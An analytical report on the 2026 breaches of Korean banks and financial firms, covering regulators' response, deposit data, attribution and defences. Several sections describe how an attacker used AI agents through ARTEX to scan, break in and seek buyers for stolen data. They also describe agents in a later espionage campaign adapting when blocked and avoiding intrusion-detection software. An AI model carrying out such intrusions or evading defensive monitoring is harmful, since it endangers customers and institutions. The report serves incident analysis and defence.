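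In November, the FSC told firms that most of the breaches had occurred in systems that control logins and access, in the interfaces that sales and management programs use to exchange data, and in development, test and temporary systems. It ordered about 580 firms to check everything that outsiders could reach. 도 (2026) reported in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* that firms had until 30 November to check systems listed in their own inventories and until 31 December to check unlisted ones. The second deadline suggests that the FSC expected firms to find systems they had not been tracking.

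Of 555 firms that had completed an earlier 12-item security check by 8 October, 130 needed to make improvements. Common problems were missing security patches, software its makers no longer supported, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. Payment firms and online lending platforms had more weaknesses than other firms. The FSC's secretary general, Shin Jin-chang, called it very painful that some firms had neglected the basics after repeated inspections, according to *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* (도, 2026). The check covered the whole sector, so it does not show that these failings caused any particular breach.

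The banks' main weakness seems to have been access rights. 류 (2026), in *탈탈 털린 은행권, 계정·접근관리 대수술*, reported on 16 November that the attackers had exploited lax permissions in the systems that loan agents, staff and contractors use. Hana had begun installing a system that limits what each account can do and records how people use it.

The FSS was also examining whether the banks' chief executives had met their legal duty to oversee internal controls. Its governor, Lee Chan-jin, told parliament on 19 October that he expected this to be the first hacking case to raise the question of a chief executive's responsibility.

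### From seven firms to 37

The official totals grew quickly after the first week.

| Date of count | Firms | Reported size of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 7 | More than 67,000 people |
| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records |
| 3 November | 37, with 40 incidents | About 473,000 records |

The rows count slightly different things, since one person can appear in several records. The last row covers every incident that firms reported to the authorities from 30 September. It includes four banks, five savings banks, five investment firms, three insurers, ten electronic payment firms, three cryptocurrency businesses and firms in other parts of the sector.

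Four banks had also reported leaks in the first week, so the later growth seems to have come entirely from other kinds of firm. If the banks' figures have not changed since October, their leaks make up only about 5 per cent of the 473,000 records leaked in what became known as a bank hacking crisis.

The evidence does not show that all 40 incidents were part of one campaign. The best evidence of a common attacker is that investigators found the same internet addresses at several of the first seven firms. On 14 October, with 16 firms on the list, the FSC was still investigating whether the incidents were connected and whether the attackers had used AI. Some of the 40 may also have been ordinary break-ins that would have happened anyway. Firms were searching their records much harder than usual in October, and regulators had threatened strict penalties for repeat incidents, so some of the increase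 probably reflects better detection. Without a count for a normal month, nobody can say how many of the 40 were out of the ordinary.

### What the attackers took

The leaked data became more sensitive as the count rose. In mid-October the FSC had confirmed no leak of account or card numbers. By 5 November the commonly leaked data included account numbers, customers' names, resident registration numbers and information about employees. The FSC had still found no leak of account passwords or other data that would let a thief make payments.

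The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) reports instead that the records contained no names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. This is almost certainly a misreading of the FSC's statement about payments. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had all announced weeks earlier that names and resident registration numbers had leaked.

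Firms also reported the theft of about 1 billion won (roughly $745,000). *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) gives the sum as $737 million, which is about a thousand times too high. The thieves took pooled customer funds from some small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment firms and online lending platforms. These funds included cryptocurrency in internet-connected wallets, reward points and lenders' deposits. As of early November, the authorities had found no individual customer who had lost money as a result.

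Other recent Korean breaches were far larger than those in the financial sector, which exposed 473,000 records. Lee reported that a leak at the streaming service Tving in June affected nearly 40 million users and one at the online retailer Coupang in 2025 affected 33 million. But Hwang Suk-jin thought the attacks on the financial sector might have been a trial run for larger ones. The possible harm is also greater than the number of records suggests, because the leaked incomes and loan limits could help fraudsters.

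### Did customers withdraw their money?

Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by 20.1 trillion won, or 3 per cent, from 675.5 trillion on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. Several newspapers connected the fall with the breaches. Edaily's *해킹 사태에 자금 썰물* (2026) described an outflow of money after the hacks, while the headline of 예 (2026), *해킹 불안했나… 5대銀 요구불예금 20兆 썰물*, presented fear of hacking only as a possible reason.

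The fall began as Shinhan announced its breach, so the timing is consistent with customers reacting to the news. Fixed-term deposits also fell, by 2.7 trillion won, after rising for five months. Customers who only wanted better interest would probably have moved some of the money into fixed-term deposits at the same banks, so the fall in both kinds of deposit is the best evidence that some customers were frightened.

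But demand deposits had fallen much further in July, two months before the first breach. The drop of 56.4 trillion won was the largest in more than six years, according to *금리상승기 예금으로 몰리는 뭉칫돈…5대은행, 한달새 42조↑* (임, 2026). After the Bank of Korea raised its main interest rate from 2.5 to 2.75 per cent on 16 July, the banks paid more on fixed-term deposits, and customers moved their money into them.

The falls in July and October both averaged 1.8 trillion won a day. The October period had a smaller share of working days, so money left somewhat faster per working day. Even so, a fall of this size was not unusual for 2026 and can be explained without hacking.

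Part of October's fall may also have reversed a recent rise. Demand deposits stood at 664.1 trillion won on 6 August. If 임 and Park were counting the same accounts, deposits then grew by about 11 trillion won by the end of September, and more than half of the October fall only cancelled that increase.

Another possible cause is companies moving their cash to earn better returns. Companies held 813 trillion won in Korean banks in August, 17.6 per cent more than a year earlier. Baek Yeon-ju, a researcher at the Korea Institute of Finance, warned that large corporate deposits can leave quickly in a crisis (임, 2026, *은행 기업예금 17.6% 급증…자금 유출 위험 대비해야*). Companies had already moved a lot of money out of demand deposits in July. Companies seeking better returns would have had little reason to care about the leak of loan applicants' phone numbers.

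Deposits in October are also evidence against a loss of confidence in the banks. By late October fixed-term deposits were growing strongly again as money came back from the stock market, and 송 (2026), in *집값 상승·'빚투'에 10월 가계대출 2.6조 늘어… 은행 예금 11조 ↑*, put the month's rise in deposits at 11 trillion won. The banks had helped attract this money by raising their rates. Some offered more than 3 per cent on three-month deposits, and up to 4 per cent on special offers. 문 (2026), in *10월 은행 가계대출 5조원 증가···기타대출 3개월 만에 늘어*, also reported that deposits rose across the banking sector in October.

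The breaches may therefore have added to the outflow in early October, but interest rates and the movement of money in and out of shares probably explain most of it. If fear drove the withdrawals, Shinhan, with about 25,000 affected customers, should have lost a larger share of its deposits than Woori or NH NongHyup, where no data leaked. Checking this would require separate figures for each bank, but the published totals combine all five.

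## How much of the attack was done by AI, and who was behind it?

In at least some of the first breaches, AI agents did much of the technical work, directed by a person whose identity remains unknown. The most detailed evidence on both points is in CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, a week after Shinhan reported its leak. The attacker had left records of AI sessions on servers where anyone on the internet could open them.

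### What CrowdStrike found

CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). The server at that address was running ARTEX and had a folder open to the public. The folder held a document in Chinese that contained instructions for an AI model on how to carry out a penetration test.

The document also contained the address of a second server, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main base. More open folders on that server held ARTEX settings and session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

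The targets in these records overlapped with the firms that had reported breaches. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), the security news site BleepingComputer thought this overlap linked the records to the breaches with high confidence. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) is a little more cautious, reporting only that the attacker "likely" used the ARTEX server against Korean firms.

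Evidence also came from outside CrowdStrike. 정 (2026) reported in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* that some of the web servers used in the attacks carried the Chinese title of ARTEX's control panel. This shows that somebody had installed ARTEX on those servers, but not what it did there.

CrowdStrike stressed that the number of victims was still unconfirmed. Its findings cover the first wave of breaches, so they do little to explain most of the 40 incidents firms had reported by 3 November.

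### Which AI models the attacker used

ARTEX connects to AI models that other companies run and has no model of its own. This attacker mainly used it with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny reported that CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably bought access through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account, which would make the attacker harder to notice and ban.

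The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the American model Grok 4.6 in some Claude Code sessions. Claude Code is a program that runs on the user's computer. It sends a request to a model, carries out the step it receives and sends back the result. The model is normally one of Anthropic's Claude models, but users can connect the program to another company's model.

The name Claude Code in the records therefore does not prove that a Claude model did any of the work. Bot Mutiny notes that the reporting does not identify the model behind the attacker's other sessions, so Claude may have done some of the work or none. The same uncertainty applies to reports that the attacker "asked Claude" where to sell stolen data. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With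 AI Agent* (2026).

CrowdStrike named none of the models that had alarmed regulators earlier in the year, such as Mythos Preview. "Flash" in a model's name usually means a faster, cheaper version. Withholding Mythos could hardly have stopped an attacker who managed with models like these.

### What ARTEX automates

A Chinese security engineer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026. 정 reported that ARTEX won a Chinese competition in September for AI agents that attack and defend computer systems.

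Once the user gives ARTEX a target, it can scan the target for vulnerabilities and work out a route of attack, as Lee explained. In *ARTEX*, Cornelißen (2026) describes a main agent that coordinates the work, with some agents planning and others carrying out the steps. Xint Web uses much the same method with a bank's permission.

Because ARTEX's source code was public, users could change almost anything about it, including the models it connected to, each agent's role and tools, and the order of the work. They could also remove any safety limits.

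### How autonomous were the attacks?

The campaign best fits the middle of the three degrees of autonomy, in which a person directs agents that do most of the work. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, described it to reporters as a human adversary using AI agents. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the attack than for others.

| Part of the attack | Who probably did it | Evidence |
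|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tools and models | The person | The set-up on the attacker's servers |
| Choosing the targets | The person | ARTEX leaves this to its user |
| Finding flaws | AI agents | CrowdStrike's account of how the attacker used ARTEX |
| Breaking in | AI agents, with an unknown amount of human approval | The same account |
| Copying customer records | Unclear | Reports do not separate the agents' work from the person's |
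| Looking for buyers | The person, with advice from an AI model | The Claude Code sessions |

Meyers seemed to go further on 20 October. When asked what the AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, he replied "All of it", according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). He meant that the AI had supplied the skills, such as finding flaws in websites and carrying out SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary web form. An attacker can depend on AI for every technical skill and still choose the victims and approve each step, so his answer does not mean the attack was fully autonomous.

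Press accounts of the Korean attacks give no figures for how often the person stepped in. The person may have typed one instruction for each bank and left, or may have corrected the agents every few minutes. Anthropic had such figures for the 2025 espionage campaign, and could compare hours of machine work with minutes of human review, because the attackers had used its own service.

The Shinhan breach shows why a single percentage for the AI's share of the attack could mislead. Getting around the identity check on the loan agents' page took some ingenuity, whether a person or an AI agent worked out how. Copying the records afterwards was repetitive, and a short script can do it without AI. The AI may therefore have done the hardest part and very little of the copying.

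### Do speed and breadth prove the use of AI?

Someone attacked at least seven financial firms within a short time. Meyers said that AI allows one person to attack many targets very quickly, but a fast, wide-ranging attack is not proof that the attacker used AI.

In March 2013, attackers hit several Korean banks in one day, long before AI agents existed. Criminals automated credential stuffing years ago, and conventional scanners are very fast.

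The Korean campaign may also have been slower than it looked, since the break-ins could have happened well before the firms disclosed them. Other attackers may have carried out some of them. 오 (2026), in *[해킹 도미노] ② 10월 해킹 대란이 남긴 질문…왜 잇따라 뚫렸나*, pointed out that North Korean groups were automating their attacks too.

Speed and breadth are still useful evidence that AI was used, though well short of proof. If an investigator starts out thinking that AI and conventional tools are equally likely, and that attacks with AI are twice as likely as conventional ones to be this fast and broad, seeing such an attack should raise the investigator's estimate for AI from 50 to 67 per cent.

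The later espionage campaign by Vapor Panda, a Chinese hacking group that also used ARTEX, gives a better measure of speed. The group issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, 37 times as many as a human would, according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). No person could type a command every 2.4 seconds for long, but a simple script could.

A simple script cannot think of a new plan. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, describes how Vapor Panda's agents changed their approach when blocked and avoided machines protected by software that watches for intruders. In one intrusion they processed about 1.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads, for planning alone. This kind of evidence comes from an agent's own records. In the Korean case, too, the session histories and the ARTEX server are much stronger evidence of AI use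 than the number of banks attacked in a week.

### Who was the attacker?

CrowdStrike did not tie the Korean attacks to any known hacking group. It concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The Korea Times reported that CrowdStrike based this assessment on the use of ARTEX and on instructions written in Chinese.

The use of ARTEX is weak evidence of an attacker's nationality because anyone could download the tool. Lim Jong-in, a Korean cybersecurity scholar, warned against blaming China based on a tool. Financial News reported that observers had found hundreds of servers around the world running ARTEX, and that four instances had turned up in Korea by 4 October (방, 2026, *신한 공격 추정 AI 해킹도구 아르텍스, 한국서 4개 발견*).

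The Chinese-language instructions are better evidence, since people usually write to an AI model in a language they know well. But the attacker could have copied them from someone else or had a model translate them. Even if the attacker is Chinese, that would not show that the Chinese government was involved. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

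The most personal clue came from a session in which the user asked for help with a CV for a job as a security researcher. The details included an age of 26, a university and a home in Guangdong, a province in southern China. According to Huxiu's *当黑客也开始“有问题问AI”* (2026), the user wanted the CV to include results achieved with ARTEX, which would connect it to the person running the tool.

However, these details conflict. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that the user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. A 19-year-old might claim to be 26 to look more experienced, but someone could also have invented the details or borrowed them from another person.

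CrowdStrike thought they probably belonged to the attacker but could not firmly establish this, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Reuters called a phone number from the report, the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter, which does not establish whether he was involved.

The evidence of a profit motive is also mixed. The attacker asked where people sell stolen Korean data and wanted help finding Telegram groups that trade it. But Bot Mutiny reports no specific plan for making money in the records. Both could be true if the attacker stole the data before considering what to do with it. The CV suggests that the attacker may also have wanted a reputation or a job.

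Questions like these make the attacker look inexperienced. The open folders are weaker evidence of inexperience, because Vapor Panda, a group active since 2021, made a similar mistake. It left a control server exposed from time to time, and CrowdStrike recovered its agents' records from that server.

### The police inquiry

Police began preliminary inquiries on 1 October, the day the first news reports appeared, and opened a formal investigation on 6 October. On 9 October they enlarged the team from 28 to 43 people, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, according to Jhoo (2026), in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*.

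They had not ruled out an organised group. By 8 October they had identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, and they said most had served to hide the attacker's real location. Smalley reported that the financial authorities had counted 33. 정 reported that the addresses were in about ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany.

Attackers can hide the origin of their traffic by sending it through one or more other computers. The bank's records show only the last computer in the chain, so investigators have to ask its operator where the traffic came from, often with the help of a foreign police force. The operator may have kept no records, and even if it did, investigators may have to repeat the process in another country. The Hong Kong server does not show where the attackers were, because people can rent servers there from anywhere.

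The case may also move to Korea's new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, which opened on 2 October and can take over cases that meet the legal definition of a serious crime. The police said they would keep investigating until any transfer to avoid a gap, according to 서 (2026), in *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*.

No arrest had been reported by early December. This is not unusual, since the attackers were still unknown in 16 of the 18 suspected overseas hacks on Korean financial firms since 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

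### ARTEX after the bank attacks

ARTEX's GitHub page had described it as a tool for learning, research and local tests, and said not to use it on live websites. After the first reports of the bank attacks, the developer, Autumn-27, added a ban on break-ins and data theft, 정 reported. On 8 October, Autumn-27 announced that ARTEX would become closed-source, with no more public versions or support. The GitHub page then disappeared, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).

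None of this disabled the copies that people already had. ARTEX runs on its user's own computers and can start without the developer's permission. Huxiu reported on 10 October that people had made hundreds of copies of the project on GitHub, and that backups of the code and a Korean-language version were still online. Anyone with the code can repair or improve it.

The copies still need an AI model, so the companies that run the models could block users who attack other people's systems, if they can recognise them. But an attacker who loses access to one model can connect ARTEX to another, and buying access through a reseller makes the attacker harder to recognise.

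CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that Vapor Panda began on 17 October, nine days after the developer's announcement. The group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. In 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. According to Cornelißen, CrowdStrike thought that the group's aims had not changed and that it had adopted ARTEX to break into more places in less time.

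Reports differ on how many of these attacks succeeded. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine organisations. The headline of Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, says 140 were compromised. The larger figure may include organisations where the group gained only limited access, so nine is the safer minimum. Both figures come from CrowdStrike's research, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) found no confirmation from a government or a victim in the reports it reviewed.

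Vapor Panda, an established espionage group, and the apparent beginner behind the Korean bank attacks both used the free tool ARTEX with a DeepSeek model, but nothing else in these accounts connects them. Other free tools were also available. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that the Russian security company Kaspersky had found Chinese-linked hackers using CyberStrikeAI, the other tool that Theori examined.

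## Did the defences adopted by July make a difference?

The outcomes of the autumn attacks do not show whether the banks' AI tools helped. Two of the three banks with first-round exemptions from network separation (Shinhan, Hana and Woori) lost data, as did one of the two without exemptions (KB Kookmin and NH NongHyup).

| Bank | AI tools by July 2026 | First-round exemption | Outcome in early October |
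|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | Generative AI for penetration tests, detection and response | Yes | About 25,000 customers' data leaked |
| Hana | AI security framework, introduced in phases | Yes | 89 customers' data leaked |
| Woori | Xint Web for testing web applications | Yes | Attempts, but no confirmed leak |
| KB Kookmin | Inspection system still being built; parent group claimed AI agents for simulated attacks and monitoring | No | 119 people's data leaked |
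| NH NongHyup | No AI agents in penetration tests | No | Attempts, but no confirmed leak |

KB Kookmin's 119 victims were 99 customers and 20 employees, according to 이 (2026) in *5대 은행장, 4년 만에 국감 증인 동시 출석…해킹 사고·보안 투자 도마*. Woori and NH NongHyup had apparently still found no leak by 3 November. The official count on that date included four banks, the same number as in the first week.

### What five cases can show

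Five banks are too few to test whether exemptions helped. If exemptions made no difference and attackers broke into two of the five banks at random, there would be a one in ten chance that those two were the ones without exemptions. Even that outcome would have been weak evidence that exemptions helped, and the actual result was far less favourable to the exempted banks.

An exemption is also a poor measure of a bank's AI defences. Woori probably didn't need one to run Xint Web, and KB Kookmin's parent group said it was running simulated attacks with AI agents without an exemption. Grouping the banks by the tools they used doesn't show whether the defences worked either. Woori and Shinhan both used AI in penetration tests but had opposite outcomes, and NH NongHyup avoided a leak without using AI agents in its tests.

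Several of the tools were also new or unfinished, including Woori's continuous testing, KB Kookmin's inspection system and Hana's framework.

The attackers may not have tried equally hard at each bank. All five banks reported attempts, but the published accounts don't include how many there were or how long they lasted. The size of the leaks doesn't measure the quality of the defences either. Shinhan lost more than 200 times as many records as KB Kookmin or Hana, but its loan agents' page may have given access to more people's data.

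### Did the tools cover the systems that attackers entered?

By July, no big bank had said that its AI tools covered the systems used by loan agents, sales staff or other employees. Woori mentioned only its main web applications. Shinhan said it was using AI "across its systems", which may or may not include the loan agents' page.

In May, Hana's parent group said it was already checking its internet-facing systems in real time. But on 6 October, 이도훈 reported that Hana was still preparing to use AI-based tools to check the services that outsiders could reach. Hana was therefore probably not using AI to check all of these services before the attack, and the sales support system that the intruders entered may have been among those not checked with AI.

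It is unclear whether Shinhan's AI-assisted tests included the loan agents' page. If they did not, the bank chose too narrow a scope. If they did, either the tool or its operators missed a serious flaw, or the tests found it and nobody fixed it in time. Only the narrow scope would leave the tool's reputation intact, since even an unrepaired finding would raise doubts about how the bank used the tool.

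The defences also left gaps in the coverage of outside contractors. Xint Web can test a page that loan agents use, but it does not inspect the agents' own computers or prevent the reuse of a stolen password. None of the banks had described an AI tool that did either.

### How Woori and NH NongHyup explained their escape

Neither bank publicly credited AI with stopping an attempt. Financial News reported on 4 October that both had blocked the attacks with their "security systems", a term too vague to identify the defences involved. Lee reported that Woori's chief executive told parliament the bank considered itself fortunate.

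The FSS governor, Lee Chan-jin, gave a more specific explanation at the same hearing on 19 October. He said the two banks had stuck to the basics, according to 임 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이찬진 "금융권 외부 노출 시스템 전수조사 다시 지시"*. Woori used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity, and NH NongHyup minimised the number of outside routes into its systems.

Han Min-soo, a member of the ruling Democratic Party, passed on further details from the banks. Woori's staff had to log in with a designated tablet or smartphone. NH NongHyup had no separate outside system for loan agents, so an attacker could not have used the route that worked at Shinhan. Edaily reported the governor as saying that NH NongHyup had no systems exposed to outside attack, but he must have meant only systems of this kind, since any bank with internet banking has to make some systems reachable from the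 internet.

Both explanations are plausible. A stolen password is of little use if the server also requires a particular device. But the intruder at Shinhan bypassed the identity check, and a second check stops that kind of attack only if the server enforces it before returning any records. Han asked the FSS to verify how well the two banks' measures had worked, and Lee Chan-jin promised to look into it. Lee's explanation was therefore an early judgement that no one had yet tested.

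Woori also benefited from warnings that Shinhan did not have. As soon as it learned of the breaches at Shinhan and KB Kookmin, its security chief started an emergency response. Staff checked all the suspect internet addresses, blocked them and searched for earlier visits, according to 이 (2026), in *[은행 보안 구멍] 해킹 공격에 줄줄이 뚫려⋯최대 4만여명 개인정보 유출 [종합]*.

The lack of credit for AI is weak evidence that it didn't help. If Xint found a faulty page in July and Woori's programmers repaired it, an attacker who tried the page in September would have failed, and Woori might never have connected the failure to the repair. Woori could check by comparing the flaws it fixed after Xint's tests with the attackers' requests.

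### How long it took to notice

Detection times are a more direct test, because two of the breached banks or their parent groups had said AI was helping them detect intruders. Shinhan took 15 hours and 26 minutes to notice the attack, and Hana took 41 hours and 44 minutes. Kim Jae-sub, a member of the opposition People Power Party, released these figures for the October hearing, as 임 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 4년 만에 모인 5대 은행장…해킹 사과·이자 장사 해명 '진땀' [종합]*.

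Fifteen hours is a long time for this kind of theft. An intruder who made two requests a second, the speed of Xint Web's safe mode, and got one record per request could copy Shinhan's roughly 25,700 leaked records in about three and a half hours.

KB Kookmin seems to have struggled to respond to the attack. Kim Yong-man, a Democratic Party lawmaker, told the hearing that attackers first struck the bank on 27 September. They returned two days later through an internet address in Vietnam and took data on 81 customers. If those 81 are among the 99 customers whose data leaked, stopping the attackers after the first attempt would have protected about four-fifths of the 99. The bank took around 80 hours to confirm signs of a leak, although its parent group had said in May that AI agents were helping to monitor its systems day and night.

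Kim also raised suspicions that staff had deleted records of the incident and that someone had ordered a cover-up. KB Kookmin's chief executive, Lee Hwan-ju, regretted that the bank had not blocked the attack quickly. He denied ordering a cover-up and said he had not heard of any such order.

These delays are evidence against the banks' claims about AI detection, but they don't prove that the tools failed. The monitoring may not have covered the systems the attackers entered. Staff may also have been slow to act on an alarm it raised, which is plausible at KB Kookmin. 임 (2026), *[기자수첩] 4년 만에 나란히 선 은행장들이 남긴 것*, a comment written after the hearing, criticised lawmakers for not establishing at which stage the bank's response broke down.

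### Too little AI, or neglected basics?

Officials used both explanations, sometimes in the same speech. On 8 October the FSC chairman, Lee Eog-weon, told parliament, "Even in some very basic areas, our response has been inadequate." The remark was reported as an admission about the government's early response, so it is weaker evidence about the banks than it might seem. He added that there was ultimately no choice but to use AI against AI attacks.

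The argument for more AI rests mainly on speed. An official at a major bank told Park that security staff working by hand could not keep up with attackers who use AI. According to FSS figures, banks had also used AI agents in only nine of 78 penetration tests by August. The attacker's success strengthens the argument, because if a free tool and inexpensive models could find the weak pages, a bank could have used something similar on them first.

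The banks also left some known flaws unfixed. Penetration tests at the 20 banks had found 4,770 flaws over five years, and 109 of them were still open in October, according to figures that Park Sang-hyuk, a Democratic Party lawmaker, presented and 이 reported. Some had gone unfixed into a third year, according to 서 and 박 (2026), in *[단독] 'AI 해킹, 발등의 불인데' 은행 매년 취약점 1000건 발생..일부 3년째 '방치'*. The banks had fixed almost 98 per cent of the flaws, which is a fairly good record, but an intruder may need only one that is still open. Nobody has publicly linked any of the 109 to the autumn attacks.

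Testers were also finding many flaws without much help from AI. *은행 '보안 구멍' 20% 늘었는데 정보보호 투자는 되레 줄어* (예, 2026) reported that the number of flaws rose by more than 20 per cent in 2025, before any bank had used an AI agent in a penetration test. Testers found another 952 in the first eight months of 2026. If these came from the 78 tests in the FSS count, the average was about 12 per test. The increase could mean that the banks' software had become less secure or that the testers had become more thorough.

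임 reported that October's sector-wide security check found failings at 130 firms, including weak authentication and access controls on systems that outsiders could reach. The attackers used the same kinds of weaknesses. However, the firms had checked themselves against a list from the regulators, so some of the 425 that passed may have missed problems. Han argued that someone should verify those results too. The published totals don't show whether the breached banks were among the 130.

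A lack of money is a less convincing explanation. 이 reported that the five big banks and the three internet-only banks budgeted 397.8 billion won for information security in 2025 but spent only 274.4 billion, or 69 per cent, down from 74.5 per cent in 2023 and 70.8 per cent in 2024. Park put the combined security spending of Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana in 2025 at nearly 124 billion won, slightly more than the 123.4 billion the eight banks left unspent.

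The underspending looks less damning when the banks are compared. KB Kookmin spent 58 per cent of its budget and lost data, but NH NongHyup spent only 53 per cent and reported no leak. A bank can also underspend because a project is late or costs less than expected. In a comment, 임 criticised the lawmakers for not asking why the money had gone unspent.

The political argument is partly about blame. Han Byung-do, the Democratic Party's floor leader, said on 20 October that the banks could not blame the hacks on AI alone. He accused them of leaving known flaws open and of taking more than three days to tell a chief executive about suspicious activity (라, 2026, *한병도 "5대 은행 해킹, AI 탓으로만 돌릴 수 없어"*). Banks have an interest in describing an attack as new and hard to stop, while politicians and regulators have an interest in attributing it to the bank's negligence.

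The evidence so far suggests that neglected security basics explain the bank breaches better than a lack of AI defences does. The attackers got in through a faulty identity check and lax permissions, and KB Kookmin lost most of its data after the first attack. The case for AI defences is more indirect, since nobody has shown that a particular tool would have prevented a particular leak. The two explanations are compatible, though, because an AI agent might find a basic flaw such as a missing permission check sooner than an annual test by people would. The bank would still have to know that the affected page exists, include it in the test, and repair what the agent finds.

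### What the banks did next

Banks started with simple repairs. They shut down weakly protected "satellite sites", the minor websites around their main services, Financial News reported on 4 October. Hana cut off outside access to its sales support system and planned stronger authentication for it. KB Kookmin searched all its systems for similar flaws and ran penetration tests. Shinhan checked all its services, kept blocking malicious addresses and worked with outside specialists to find other ways in for an attacker, according to 이도훈.

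The banks then promised to spend more on cybersecurity. Most of the figures below come from Jun (2026), *Major banks plan bigger cybersecurity budgets for 2027*, and those for Woori and Shinhan come from Park.

| Bank | Plan for 2027 | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KB Kookmin | Security budget of more than 100 billion won | Up from 86.1 billion, or at least 16% |
| Hana | Security budget of more than 100 billion won | Up more than 50% |
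| NH NongHyup | Security budget of about 100 billion won, under consideration | Up around 20% |
| Woori | Higher spending on security systems, under consideration | Up more than 20% |
| Shinhan | Budget at "the highest level in the industry" | No amount disclosed |

Woori was also considering expanding its specialist security staff by at least 10 per cent. Hana's chief executive promised parliament a larger security workforce, and KB Kookmin's chief executive promised to secure enough people as well as money.

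A larger budget helps only if the bank spends it. If KB Kookmin again spent 58 per cent of its budget, raising the budget from 86.1 billion to 100 billion won would add about 8 billion won of actual spending, while spending all of the existing budget would add about 36 billion.

The banks' new AI projects vary in how well they fit the autumn attacks. Hana is working on systems that respond in real time to hacking attempts on its devices and servers, which could shorten the delay of almost 42 hours. It also wants a platform for automated penetration testing. KB Kookmin is trying out AI defences from several security firms, including Stealth Solution, while its own ethical hackers measure how well they work against different AI-driven attacks. The bank should learn more from these tests than from a supplier's claims. Park reported that Woori was using Xint alongside tools it had developed itself.

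NH NongHyup's main project is the least relevant to these breaches. In the second half of 2027, the bank plans to introduce an AI red-teaming system, which will look for weaknesses in AI models and the data and services around them from an attacker's point of view. The bank will need such tests as it puts more AI into its services, but they may do little to protect an ordinary web page with a faulty login.

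On 14 October the FSC said it would push for large firms to assess their vulnerabilities at least twice a year instead of once, according to 도. If tests and repairs take as long as before, this would cut the average time a flaw stays unfixed by about three months. The FSC also planned an AI-based system for finding vulnerabilities and was considering shared monitoring for smaller firms.

Another proposal was to pay outsiders for finding flaws. The FSS and the FSI already do this through a bug bounty programme, but only once a year. Han said its rewards were about a sixth of those at the Korea Internet & Security Agency, the government's general internet security body. Lee Chan-jin said the FSS would prepare to raise them to the agency's level.

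Before the end of October, the banks faced another urgent flaw. It was in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, and could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Jun reported that banks inspected the affected services and applied security measures, and that some suspended services while they dealt with the flaw.

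## Should Korea end network separation to let banks use AI in defence?

By December 2026 the FSC planned to fully exempt financial firms with strong security from network separation and widen the exceptions for others. The autumn breaches delayed this policy by about a month but did not change its direction.

### Policy after the breaches

On 4 October, four days after Shinhan reported its leak, FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon told an emergency meeting that the sector had to quickly build defences that "meet AI with AI". A senior official said the same day that this meant easing network separation faster. The official also said that the rule had little direct connection with the leaks, as 박 and 조 (2026) reported in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절*.

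Two days later the FSC postponed its choice of firms for the second round of security exemptions, which had been due on 7 October. 박 and 조 called this a zigzag. They thought the regulators wanted to look more closely at applicants' security because Shinhan and Hana, which already had exemptions, had lost data. 서 later said the regulators had postponed the choice to deal with the breaches first. Both explanations may be true.

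The FSC finished the round in early November, choosing 13 firms for up to 15 places. 서 named nine of them:

- Banks: NH NongHyup and IBK (Industrial Bank of Korea)
- Insurers: Samsung Life, Kyobo Life and Shinhan Life
- Payment firms: KakaoPay and Toss Pay
- Securities firm: Toss Securities
- Card company: KB Kookmin Card

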